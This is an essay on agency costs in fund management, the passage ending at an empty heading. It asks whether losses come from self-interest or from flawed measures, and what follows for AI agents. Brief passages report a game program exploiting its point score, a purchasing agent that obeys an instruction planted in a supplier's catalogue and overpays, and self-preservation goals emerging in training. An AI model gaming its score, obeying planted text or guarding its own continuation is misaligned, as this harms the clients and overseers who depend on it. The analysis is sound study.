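# Whether agency costs in asset management come from self-interest or from flawed evaluation, and what that implies for AI agents

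## What agency costs are and how to tell their causes apart

Asset management is the business of investing other people's money. Households, pension funds, universities and insurers hand over their savings, and professional managers decide which shares, bonds and other assets to buy with them. Much of this money sits in mutual funds, companies that pool the money of many shareholders and invest it in a single portfolio. Mutual funds and similar regulated funds held $88.0 trillion worldwide at the end of 2025, and 76.0 million American households owned such funds, according to ICI's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026). (ICI is the Investment Company Institute, the trade association of the American fund industry.)

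Economists have studied for decades how managers fail their clients, and the usual explanation is self-interest. That explains theft well, but it fits less well when a manager does exactly what the employer's performance measure rewards and the client still loses, because an agent with nothing to gain might do the same. This distinction matters now that people delegate work to AI agents, programs that plan and act towards a goal with limited human involvement. These programs draw no salary, but their developers train and select them on measured results. How much of finance's long record of failed delegation applies to AI agents therefore depends on which failures a faulty measure can cause without anyone profiting.

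### Who hires whom, and how managers earn their pay

A saver who buys into a mutual fund delegates investment decisions through a chain of parties. The fund hires an advisory firm, whose portfolio managers choose the investments. The firm usually charges a percentage of the assets it manages. The fund pays this charge out of shareholders' pooled money, along with the costs of administration, accounting and distribution. The yearly total, as a share of assets, is the fund's expense ratio. According to ICI's *US Fund Expenses and Fees* (2026), the average ratio in 2025, weighted by fund size, was 0.64 percent for actively managed equity mutual funds and 0.05 percent for index funds, which replicate a published list of securities. An investor with $100,000 in an active fund charging the average would pay $640 a year, whether the fund did well or badly.

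The person who picks the shares works under a different contract. *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (Ma, Tang and Gomez, 2018) covers the pay disclosures of more than 4,500 American funds from 2006 to 2011. Almost all of the funds reported a variable bonus, and 79.0 percent explicitly tied it to the fund's investment performance, measured over periods that ranged from one quarter to ten years and averaged three years. About half linked the bonus to the advisory firm's overall profits, and only 19.6 percent mentioned the amount of money in the fund. Among the funds that gave figures, about 70 percent set the maximum bonus at or above base salary, and 35 percent set it at more than double base salary.

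Performance here usually means returns relative to a benchmark, which may be a market index or a group of rival funds. In about 71 percent of American funds, the manager's pay depends wholly or partly on a comparison with rivals, according to *Peer versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers*. ICI found that 95 percent of households with mutual funds consider how a fund has performed against an index. By this standard, a manager who loses 20 percent of a client's money while the index falls 25 percent has done well.

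Funds are also measured by snapshots, which are readings of holdings or value at one known date, such as the end of a quarter. A list of what a fund held on 31 March leaves out what it held on the 24th. Clients respond to what they see by adding or withdrawing money, and these flows usually follow past returns. They can be large. According to ICI's *US Mutual Funds* (2026), investors took $552 billion more out of American mutual funds in 2025 than they put in, which was 1.9 percent of what the funds had held when the year began. (The figure counts money market funds too.) Because the firm charges a percentage of assets, flows change its revenue directly. If new money takes a fund from $1 billion to $1.5 billion at a charge of 0.64 percent, the clients' yearly bill rises from $6.4 million to $9.6 million, even if the investing has not improved.

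Any of these quantities can serve as a score, a measure someone uses to judge, pay, train or select an agent. The score is different from what the client wants, which is something like a decent retirement at a bearable risk.

### Agency cost and its three parts

In economics, an agent is a party who acts on behalf of a principal, whose interests the work should serve. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), the standard account of agency costs, defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them and delegate some decision-making authority. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching the agent and restricting it through budgets, operating rules and pay schemes. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guaranteeing good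 conduct or compensation, as when a manager buys insurance that would repay clients after a fraud. Residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would have served the principal best.

The parts of agency costs trade off against each other. A client could reduce the residual loss by checking every trade, but a client with the time and skill to do that hardly needs a manager. Some residual loss therefore remains in any sensible arrangement, and Jensen and Meckling say explicitly that it is compatible with efficiency.

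Their definition of residual loss puts a dollar figure on the difference between two sets of decisions, without reference to motive. Motive is part of their explanation. They write that if both parties maximise their own utility, there is good reason to believe that the agent will not always act in the principal's interest. That was a reasonable place to start for company managers, their main subject, but it leaves open whether a residual loss can arise in other ways. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a paper on AI, states that divergence between agent and principal "does not require psychological self-interest", and lists misspecified goals, incomplete context and stale memory among the causes.

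### Three causes in one formula

Suppose the agent has to choose an action $a$, such as a portfolio. The principal wants $V(a)$ to be as large as possible. The agent picks the action that maximises

$$\hat{E}\,[\,\alpha S(a) + \beta B(a)\,]$$

where $S$ is the score and $B$ is the private payoff, a gain that reaches the agent, or the firm behind it, and is no part of what the principal wants or measures. Stolen money is the plainest case, but an easy life or a favour from a broker counts too. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the pull of each term. (A bonus that depends on the score belongs in $\alpha$ and not in $B$, a point that matters a good deal below.) The hat over the $E$ marks an expectation under the agent's own beliefs about what each action will bring, which may be wrong.

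If the private payoff $B$ is zero, $S$ ranks actions as $V$ does, and the agent's beliefs are correct, then the agent does what the principal would want and there is no residual loss. So a residual loss must involve a private payoff, a difference in how $S$ and $V$ rank actions, or a false belief, and it often involves more than one.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that a contract that pays on anything other than the principal's objective will not, in general, produce the best attainable incentives, even if the agent does not mind risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, cite a repair shop that pays its mechanics per completed repair, which leads them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. They also cite a case without wages, in which OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game and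 rewarded it with the points available along the course. The program learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race.

False belief is a separate cause of agency costs, and improving the measure used to judge an agent does not correct it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a purchasing program that compares suppliers' quotes and reorders stock. One supplier plants an instruction in its catalogue page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The program takes this as fact and places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. Its own instruction to select on price and delivery was sound, and it gained nothing by overpaying. Darapaneni and colleagues also count hidden action, the principal's inability to see what the agent did, as a source of loss. It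 seems better to treat hidden action as the reason a loss persists, since an agent with the right aim and the right beliefs would do no damage even when unobserved.

The model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) is close to the formula. An AI agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, and maximises the firm's expected profit plus a "proxy score" that the task yields and the owner does not value. It diverts capacity up to the point where one more unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it would add to the proxy score. The loss comes from a criterion that mixes what the owner wants with something the owner does not want, and nobody pockets anything. In this model too, error is separate from a faulty criterion, because a debugging attempt that fails still counts as useful work.

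### The replacement test

The replacement test checks whether a failure depends on private gain. It replaces the manager with an agent that maximises the same score but has no private payoff ($B = 0$), to see whether the failure recurs.

If a manager steals from the fund, the replacement ends the theft, because it has no bank account to fill and taking money out would lower the fund's return and therefore the replacement's score. Another manager might believe that an unusual portfolio would serve the client best but copy the index instead, because a bad year would look terrible unless everyone else had one too. If the score heavily penalizes shortfalls against the index, the replacement copies the index as well.

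Some invented numbers show how the causes interact. Let the manager have three options, with these values:

| Action | Value to client ($V$) | Score ($S$) | Private payoff ($B$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow best judgement | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Copy the index | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Steal | 2 | 5 | 9 |

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, stealing has the highest total, 14, and the client loses 8 relative to the best option. If $B$ is zero, copying the index has the highest total, and the client loses 3. The incentive to copy was already present, but stealing had a higher total. If the employer instead leaves $B$ unchanged and raises $\alpha$, the weight on the score, to 4, copying totals 32, stealing 29 and best judgement 24, so heavier performance pay replaces theft with index-copying.

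Real firms appear to use performance pay in this way. Ma and colleagues found that funds are more likely to tie bonuses to performance where conflicts of interest look worse, for instance where the advisory firm belongs to a bank or broker, or where the manager is neither a founder nor a major owner of the firm. They read this as sensible contract design, and it may well be. They also found little evidence that funds with performance-based pay did better afterwards. This would make sense if firms had already fitted their contracts to their circumstances, but it fits equally well with the pay removing one kind of loss and adding another.

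Setting $B$ to zero does not change the agent's beliefs, so a failure that remains may come from the score or from the agent's own error. One way to tell these apart is to check whether managers make the same choice with their own savings, which nobody scores.

### Self-interest as the channel of the score

Self-interest also plays a part when a manager copies the index, even though the case looks like one of bad evaluation. The manager cares about looking bad because pay and career depend on it. In the formula, a human's $\alpha$ consists largely of bonuses, promotions and the fear of dismissal. Without those, and without pride, the manager would have no reason to care about the score. A firm can create this self-interest without a bonus contract. Ma and colleagues found that the threat of dismissal and clients' tendency to withdraw money after poor returns act as substitutes for explicit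 performance pay.

So the manager's copying depends on both a score that penalises departing from the index and a personal gain from scoring well. Removing either would stop the copying, which means neither self-interest nor evaluation alone is to blame. We can instead ask which of the two can be removed. With human managers, an employer can work on either, by changing the measure or by making less depend on it.

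A trained system gets its $\alpha$ from training rather than from the self-interest that gives a score its influence over humans. Over many rounds, training adjusts the system towards whatever behaviour raised the score. The boat that circled for points did not need to want points or have any use for them. Selection can have the same effect without any motive. If a firm keeps only the managers or programs with the highest scores, those that remain will tend to behave as if they had been maximising the score, whatever they were really doing. Developers can soften the optimisation, but it also makes the system competent, so the measure is the more natural thing to repair. Incentive pay, the standard remedy for human managers, "has no purchase" on such an agent, as Darapaneni and colleagues put it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, is similarly doubtful about incentive design, and also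 about monitoring and enforcement when agents work at great speed and scale.

Agency theory takes the agent's separate goals as given and looks for incentives to redirect them, whereas AI developers try to install the right goals from the start. Korinek and Balwit (2022) argue in *Aligned with Whom?* that these are fundamentally the same problem. An employer is like a programmer who cannot rewrite the worker's dislike of hard work and so needs a workaround, though parents and military leaders do change people's goals to some extent. The argument seems right about the resulting actions, since an index-hugging portfolio costs the client the same whoever or whatever chose it. But how the cost arose still matters for working out which cause can be corrected.

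Self-interest also restrains people as well as tempting them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person, each rewarded only for moving boxes across a room, when a vase turns up in the path. The robot's reward does not depend on the vase, so it knocks the vase over. The person walks around it, because anyone who breaks it could have to pay for the damage, lose their job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. These consequences are negative values of $B$ in the formula, so setting $B$ to zero removes them along with the temptations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that AI agents inside organisations face no real consequences for breaking standards of conduct that an employee would hesitate to break.

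Removing the private payoff from embezzlement can prevent the theft but make falsified accounts more likely. An embezzler usually takes the money and then falsifies the accounts to hide the theft. The replacement has no reason to take the money, but falsifying the accounts would still raise any score based on them, and fear of prison would not deter it.

### Limits of the test

The replacement test sorts failures by what they depend on, but it doesn't measure how much they cost clients. The losses of 8 and 3 in the table came from made-up numbers. In a real fund, a failure that remains after the replacement might cost clients a few hundredths of a percent a year or most of their savings. Measuring that loss requires data on returns, fees and holdings.

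Whether an agency cost is attributed to self-interest or flawed evaluation also depends on what one counts as the agent's score. Growth in a fund's assets is a private payoff to the advisory firm if the clients don't benefit from a bigger fund. If the firm then trains a program to bring in assets, that growth becomes the program's score, and the same failure occurs in an agent with no self-interest, although whoever chose its target was self-interested.

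The test also does not predict what a particular agent will do, because it substitutes an ideal maximiser and real agents fall short of that ideal. A trained system may never find the action that exploits its score, or its training may have given it other habits that prevent it from taking that action. It may also have acquired something like a $B$ of its own. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points to evidence that conflicting goals, including self-preservation, can emerge from training without anyone having specified them. If a failure survives the test, an agent without private gain could commit it, but finding out whether a given index fund, hedging program or language model does so requires observing it.

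## Failures that need someone to profit: theft, favouritism and hidden fees

Theft is the simplest failure that stops when the manager has nothing to gain. In a Ponzi scheme, a manager takes clients' money, sends them statements showing invented profits, and uses newer clients' deposits to pay those who withdraw. Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager, ran the best-known one until his arrest in December 2008. Most of the gain goes to the manager and some to clients who leave early, while those still invested at the end bear the losses. If the manager had nothing to gain, the false statements might continue even though the theft would stop, as with embezzlement.

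American mutual funds usually set their share price once a day, at 4 pm New York time, and an order that arrives later should get the next day's price. Late trading means giving such an order that day's 4 pm price instead. In 2003 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, exposed deals that let the hedge fund Canary Capital Partners buy at the 4 pm price when it could already see the evening's news. In return, Canary placed money in products that earned fees for the companies that helped it.

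Suppose a fund has a million shares at $10 each, and news after the close will raise the value of its holdings by 2 percent. After the news, a late trader buys 100,000 new shares at the old price of $10. The next day the fund has $10.2 million in holdings and the trader's $1 million in cash, or about $10.18 a share. Without the late trade, each share would have been worth $10.20. The trader gains about $18,200, and the other shareholders lose the same amount. A manager who was judged on the fund's return and offered nothing for accepting the order would refuse it, because it lowers that return.

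### Favouritism inside fund families

Nearly all American mutual funds belong to families, groups of funds that one company manages. Each fund has its own shareholders, and the manager owes a legal duty to them, not to the family. But the company earns more from some funds than from others, so it can profit by moving returns from one fund's shareholders to another's.

Gaspar, Massa and Matos (2006), in *Favoritism in Mutual Fund Families?*, looked for such transfers among the actively managed equity funds of the 50 largest American fund families between 1991 and 2001. One reason to expect them is that fees differ within a family. The most expensive quarter of each family's funds cost clients an average of 2.2 percent a year, including sales charges, while the cheapest quarter cost 0.9 percent. Another reason is that new money goes disproportionately to the funds with the best recent returns,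 so a family attracts more money with one excellent fund and one poor fund than with two average ones.

High-value funds might outperform low-value ones even when the funds are unconnected, so a gap within a family isn't enough to show favouritism. Gaspar and colleagues therefore paired each high-value fund with the low-value funds in its own family and calculated the difference between their monthly returns, each measured relative to the average for its investment style. They then replaced the low-value fund with one from outside the family that had the same style and similar fees, past performance or age, depending on the test, and calculated the difference again. If a family is moving returns between its funds, the gap should be wider in the real pairs than in the artificial ones.

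| What makes a fund valuable to the family | Gap within the family (% a month) | Gap with an outside match (% a month) | Extra gap (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fees | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.052 |
| High return since January | 0.665 | 0.492 | 0.173 |
| Youth | 0.004 | −0.021 | 0.025 (not significant) |

Without the outside match, the gap blamed on the families in the second row would have been almost four times too large. After further adjustments, the estimated advantage was 4 to 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month for high-fee funds and 21 to 28 for funds with high recent returns. An advantage of 28 basis points a month comes to more than 3 percent a year, several times what most investors pay in fees. The effect was also larger in families with many funds, which have more opportunities to transfer returns.

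Gaspar and colleagues also looked at how fund companies might favour some of their funds over others. One way is to give them shares from initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. These shares often jump in price on the first day, and a fund family has some say over which of its funds receive them. The IPOs held by high-fee funds rose 44.0 percent on average on the first day, compared with 30.6 percent for those held by low-fee funds. Another way is to have a low-value fund buy what a high-value fund is selling, or the reverse, so that the favoured fund gets a better price. Families whose funds traded more in opposite directions had wider gaps between favoured and other funds.

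The evidence on methods is weaker than the evidence on returns, because funds reported their holdings only every few months and researchers could not see the actual trades. Better records exist for at least one case, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, found that Dreyfus had given one small fund a disproportionate share of popular IPOs. First-day gains supplied more than half of that fund's early returns. The fund reached the top of published rankings, and its assets grew from $2 million to $154 million in a year.

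Later studies disagree about how widespread the practice is. *Familial support in the mutual fund performance competition*, a master's thesis by Wang, used a modified version of the same method and found no sign of it. *ESG favoritism in mutual fund families* (2024) reports that families favour funds marketed as environmentally and socially responsible, by around 2 percent a year. Favouritism probably exists, but its typical size is hard to estimate.

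Favouritism between funds benefits the management company and the favoured fund's shareholders. Clients as a group may lose nothing, because one fund's gain is another's loss. An agent that ran only the low-value fund and was scored on its return would refuse to give up the fund's IPO shares, whereas an agent that ran the whole family and was scored on fee income would reallocate them.

Fund families also use some of their funds to help others that are in trouble. Bhattacharya, Lee and Pool (2012), in *Conflicting Family Values in Mutual Fund Families*, studied funds that invest only in other funds of the same family, which pension plans had adopted widely. When clients rush to leave an ordinary fund, it may have to sell its holdings quickly at bad prices. In the tenth of funds with the heaviest withdrawals, outside investors took out about 5.6 percent of the fund's assets in the period measured,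 and the family's own funds of funds put in about 0.6 percent, more than they put into any other tenth. None of the prospectuses in the study mentioned helping troubled funds as a purpose.

These purchases later performed badly, so the funds of funds do not seem to have been buying bargains. In a calculation they call crude, Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that investors in the funds of funds lost about $88 million a month across the industry, while the distressed funds saved about $107 million. On these figures, the rescue benefited the fund family as a whole at the expense of the funds of funds' investors.

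Part of this buying would survive the replacement test, because an agent with nothing to gain would still do it if it followed a rebalancing rule. Many funds of funds hold fixed proportions of different assets, so they buy more of whatever has fallen, and some of that money reaches distressed funds without anyone planning a rescue. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated the target proportions and found that rebalancing explained only part of the pattern.

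The rest requires a manager to accept a worse record to benefit the fund family. Bhattacharya called this baffling in Financial Planning's *Fund Families are 'Playing Fast and Loose'*, since managers' careers usually depend on their own fund's performance. His paper suggests that managers may accept it because their pay also depends on the family's results. Ma and colleagues found that such pay is common.

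### Commissions, undisclosed costs and shirking

With commissions, the gain is closer to the person giving the advice. A broker who earns money on every trade can recommend trades that the client does not need, which is known as churning. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, also describe bank managers who recommend high-commission deposits that do not suit the client, and insurance agents who obscure what a policy excludes. Without the commission, unnecessary trades only lower the client's return, and an agent scored on that return would not make them. (Some advisers sincerely believe in what they sell, and removing the commission would not cure that.)

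Other costs are left out of a fund's expense ratio, including the commissions it pays brokers out of clients' money. A management company can therefore overpay a broker and receive something in return, such as research it would otherwise have bought itself. Gaspar and colleagues cite evidence that fund families which paid an underwriter more in commissions also received more of its underpriced IPOs. Clients may get some of that money back, but the shares may go to a different fund from the one that paid the commissions. An agent with no use for the broker's favours would look for the cheapest way to trade.

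Shirking benefits a manager by saving effort. A manager who skips the research and copies last year's portfolio still collects a salary. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains that an agent has reason to cut corners when the principal cannot observe its effort. A bad result does not prove that the agent shirked, because bad luck can also cause one. Software has no desire to avoid effort, but running it costs money, so whoever pays for the computing can gain by making it do less.

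### Different conduct under the same rules

If rules and pay schemes alone produced misconduct, advisers working under the same ones would offend at about the same rate. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) tests this with the records of about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. It counts criminal, civil and regulatory cases that ended against the adviser, customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award, and job losses after allegations. It excludes complaints that were denied, withdrawn or still pending.

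By this definition, 7.28 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and about 0.6 percent acquired a new one each year. The median settlement was $40,000. Between a quarter and a third of the advisers with a record had offended more than once. Egan and colleagues calculate that this share would be about 2 percent if misconduct were random. Doctors face malpractice claims at a roughly similar yearly rate, but more than half of American doctors have had one, so the claims are spread much more evenly.

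Past offenders were also five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. This held when Egan and colleagues compared them with other advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year, who presumably worked under much the same rules. People in the same job therefore seem to differ in $\beta$, the weight given to private gain in the previous section's formula.

The comparison isolates character only imperfectly. Two advisers in one office may have very different clients, and a client who knows about an old complaint may be quicker to make a new one. About a quarter of the disputes alleged unsuitable investments, which an adviser could have recommended in good faith. Still, Egan and colleagues found similar patterns when they counted only clear dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised trading, so honest mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the original result.

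More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to move to firms that already employed more past offenders, and these firms were less likely to dismiss people for new misconduct. Misconduct was also more common at firms that served retail investors. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in clients who do not know that adviser records exist or how to read them.

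A firm that replaces its advisers with a single program removes the differences between individual advisers, but differences between firms can remain because each firm still decides what its program recommends.

### A program that held too much cash

Robo-advisers are programs that choose and maintain a portfolio for each client, usually based on a questionnaire about goals and attitude to risk. They earn no commission and have no career to protect. Yet according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), one of them benefited its owner at its clients' expense.

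Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a program from the American broker Charles Schwab, put part of each client's money in cash. Schwab moved that cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients. It advertised the program as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. Schwab's own data showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. But from March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab described the cash in its disclosures as the result of a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology".

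Suppose a client has $50,000 in the program, which keeps $5,000 of it in cash. If the bank earns 2.5 percentage points more on the cash than it pays the client, it makes $125 a year, which amounts to an annual fee of 0.25 percent of the whole portfolio. The client sees no charge, and may also miss out on higher returns from shares or bonds.

Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's head of enforcement, said that the amount of cash was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. About $52 million was repaid gains with interest, and $135 million was a penalty.

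The replacement test can mislead here because the manager was already a machine with nothing to gain. Replacing it with another such machine would change nothing if the instructions stayed the same. The private payoff went to the firm, and without the bank's profit on the cash, Schwab would have had much less reason to choose an allocation that its own analysis counted against.

Schwab's program is unlikely to be a special case. Many robo-advisers charge a percentage of assets, which removes a broker's incentive to trade too often. But Feng and colleagues point out that robo-advisers' portfolios often favour funds from the company that runs the service, which then earns a second fee. Payments for sending orders to particular trading firms, or revenue shared with affiliates, can also bias recommendations. Clients may find this bias harder to notice in a program than in a salesman, because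 a salesman's reason to sell is obvious.

### Paying AI providers by the token

Companies that offer AI agents have similar opportunities. They often charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. If a token sells for $p$ and costs $c$ to produce, the provider's profit on a job that takes $x$ tokens is $(p-c)x$, which does not directly depend on the quality of the work.

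Sreenivas and Larson (2026) point out in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* that a provider paid per token gains from long answers and from too much reasoning about easy problems, both of which raise $x$. It also gains from secretly using a cheaper model, which lowers $c$. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen add that subscriptions create the opposite problem with length, because the customer pays a fixed amount and every token the provider saves is profit, even if the work gets worse.

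These arguments are about incentives, and there is much less evidence that providers act on them. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite complaints from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that it had become worse at complex engineering work. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two changes, one that let the model decide how long to think and one that set its default effort to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen take this as support for their view that agents behave as if they were maximising profit. But the changes also made the product faster, which many customers want, and using fewer tokens reduces revenue from customers who pay by the token. The example shows that a provider's design choices can lower an agent's effort without the customer having any say, but it doesn't establish why the provider made those choices.

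A customer could instead pay for results. Sreenivas and Larson model a contract in which the provider receives a share $s$ of the value of the work and bears the cost of the tokens. With model $m$, quality rises with the number of tokens and then levels off:

$$q_m(x) = M_m\,(1 - e^{-k_m x})$$

Here $M_m$ is the best quality the model can reach, and $k_m$ is how quickly it gets there. The provider picks the model and the number of tokens $x$ that maximise $s\,q_m(x) - c_m x$, where $c_m$ is the cost per token in the same units as quality. It produces no tokens with model $m$ unless its share $s$ exceeds $\tau_m = c_m/(M_m k_m)$. When the better model has the higher threshold, the provider prefers the cheaper one until $s$ is large enough for the extra quality to justify the extra cost.

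Suppose the cheap model can reach a quality of 60 with a threshold of 0.04, and the better model can reach 80 with a threshold of 0.08. The provider switches to the better model only when its share reaches about 47 percent, which gives a quality of about 66 and leaves the customer with 35 after paying the provider. If the customer offers 20 percent instead, the provider uses the cheap model and quality falls to 48, but the customer keeps 38, so this customer does better by knowingly accepting the weaker model. Paying for results makes the provider care about quality, but it does not eliminate the residual loss.

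It also requires a measure of quality, which can itself be flawed. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues, who calculated the best contract for getting a provider to use the strongest of three models. The contract pays 3 cents for any long answer, without a quality check, and 47 cents for a short answer judged good in comparison with another model's. This worked better than simpler contracts, given how often each model wrote long answers. But a provider that could make the weaker models write more could collect the 3 cents for padding.

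### Who can still be held responsible

In the Schwab case, automation moved the conflict of interest from the adviser to the firm. The same can happen with favouritism, commissions and shirking if the company that builds or deploys an AI agent gains from them. The agent might also acquire goals of its own in training, but these failures don't require it. Because the firm has interests, the usual remedies for self-interest can still be applied to it.

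Disclosure is one of these remedies. In a later notice, Charles Schwab tells customers to understand the role of cash before they enrol, and says that the company earns income from that cash. A client who reads this can compare the service with one that charges an open fee. But adviser misconduct records are public too, and many past offenders still find clients, so disclosures probably work best when regulators or professional buyers also read them.

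Separating duties depends less on clients to catch abuse. Ponzi schemes are much harder to run when an independent bank holds the assets and reports their value directly to clients. To prevent favouritism, a fund family can fix each fund's share of an IPO before anyone knows how the price will move. A robo-adviser could separate the people who set the cash allocation from the bank that profits from it, and keep their pay independent of the bank's earnings. A customer who pays for AI work by results needs someone other than the provider to judge those results.

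Liability directly reduces what a firm can expect to gain from such a scheme. If the $52 million that Schwab's subsidiaries gave up roughly equals what they had gained, a total bill of $187 million makes the scheme unprofitable only when the chance of getting caught is above about 28 percent. Including legal costs and damage to the firm's reputation would lower that figure. Liability is harder to assign when two firms are involved in running one agent. A wealth manager might deploy an agent that runs on another company's model. The manager would earn money from the cash the agent holds, while the model's provider would earn money from the tokens it uses. A court or regulator would have to work out which firm made the choice that harmed the client, so both would need to keep records of the instructions and settings they gave the agent.

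## Mistaken beliefs: managers who lose their own money the same way

Researchers can look for false beliefs by comparing how professionals invest their clients' money with how they invest their own. An adviser who recommends a fund only for the commission has little reason to put personal savings into it, while one who thinks the fund is good will buy it for clients and for themselves. If professionals invest both sets of money the same way, a conflict of interest can't be the whole cause of the clients' losses.

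### Canadian advisers and their clients

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, made this comparison with a large sample of Canadian financial advisers. The advisers traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive, actively managed funds, and diversified too little. They did all this with their own money as well as their clients'. Their net returns were about −3 percent a year, similar to their clients'. (This is a shortfall against market investments of similar risk, so the accounts could still grow in a good year.)

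An earlier draft, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016), gives more detail. It covers 4,733 advisers and 565,780 clients at three firms between 1999 and 2013. A later draft used a smaller sample, of 3,276 advisers at two firms according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor’s Personal Investing Performance?*, so the published figures differ somewhat from these:

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
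| Past-year return of funds bought (average percentile) | 60 | 63 |
| Share of purchases in passive funds | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Yearly expenses of funds bought | 2.36% | 2.41% |
| Yearly turnover in ordinary taxable accounts | 27.5% | 40.5% |
| Risk-adjusted return after all costs | −2.67% | −2.46% |

Someone who ignored past returns would buy at about the 50th percentile, so both groups chased returns, the advisers slightly more. Before costs, neither group did measurably better or worse than the market, so fees account for most of the shortfall. The advisers also received commissions on their own purchases, without which their result would have been −3.17 percent.

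The similarity could arise because clients choose advisers who share their tastes. To check this, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed clients whose adviser died, retired or resigned. These clients' return chasing moved about 30 percent of the way towards that of the new adviser's other clients. The researchers also found that when an adviser bought a fund for the first time, there was a 39 percent chance that at least one of the adviser's clients did so in the same month, compared with 2 to 4 percent for randomly matched clients of another adviser.

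The advisers seem not to have bought costly funds only to reassure clients, because they kept buying them after they stopped advising. Clients couldn't see the advisers' accounts, but an adviser could always mention them. Linnainmaa and colleagues had records for about 500 advisers from before and after they left the job. The funds these people bought fell only from the 63rd percentile of past returns to the 61st, and their rank by cost hardly moved. Nearly 99 percent of their purchases still went into active funds. An exact copy of the clients' portfolio would also have reassured clients most, and holding one would have raised the advisers' own returns by about 1.1 percentage points a year.

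Self-interest did affect some trades. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015), in *Costly Financial Advice*, an earlier draft of the same research, looked at funds that pay the adviser a commission at purchase, typically 5 percent. A client who sells within about seven years pays a charge that shrinks each year. Once the charge expires, the adviser can move the client to a new fund and collect another commission, which would be $1,000 on a $20,000 holding. Advisers tended to move clients at that point, almost always into a fund of the same style and with no evident need for the change.

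In the 2015 draft, differences in advisers' pay explained 0.4 percent of the variation in clients' return chasing, and adding the advisers' own return chasing raised this to 11.2 percent. This is good evidence that advisers' beliefs explain why one adviser's clients differ from another's. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because a commission that tempted every adviser equally would harm all clients without creating differences between them.

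### Mortgage specialists and their homes

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, a business called securitisation. Many people later suspected that securitisation specialists had known the housing market would crash and kept selling anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by looking up the specialists' own homes in public property records.

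"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" compares 400 mid-level securitisation managers, drawn from the attendance list of a January 2006 industry conference, with two groups of the same size. One group was analysts who worked for similar financial firms and covered large companies outside homebuilding. The other was lawyers of similar age and location who did not practise property law. House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30 percent. Anyone who saw this coming could have sold a home between 2004 and 2006, or at least put off buying a second one.

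In 2005, the securitisation managers bought more homes and sold fewer than the analysts or the lawyers. For every 100 homeowners in their group, the managers made 12.1 purchases of a second home or a more expensive one, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. They made 2.4 sales without buying a replacement, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. Over the whole decade, the managers' homes performed significantly worse as investments than the homes of either other group. The gap in purchases between managers and analysts was also wider in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme, than around New York.

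These results count strongly against the idea that the managers foresaw the crash, but the evidence that they were more optimistic than other people is patchier. The gap with the analysts was clear in 2005 and smaller in 2004 and 2006. When Cheng and colleagues compared managers and analysts within the same 19 firms, they found a clear gap in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007 but not in 2004–2005. The managers' incomes had also risen faster than the analysts', and people with large bonuses buy houses. (Many of them sold again between 2007 and 2009, which suggests that they had misjudged how long the income would last.)

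A house is also a place to live, and the property records don't show whether someone bet against housing in other ways. The managers also weren't subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit whose loans went into many of the securities. A manager could have expected house prices in general to hold up while knowing that a particular bundle of loans was bad.

### Where the beliefs came from

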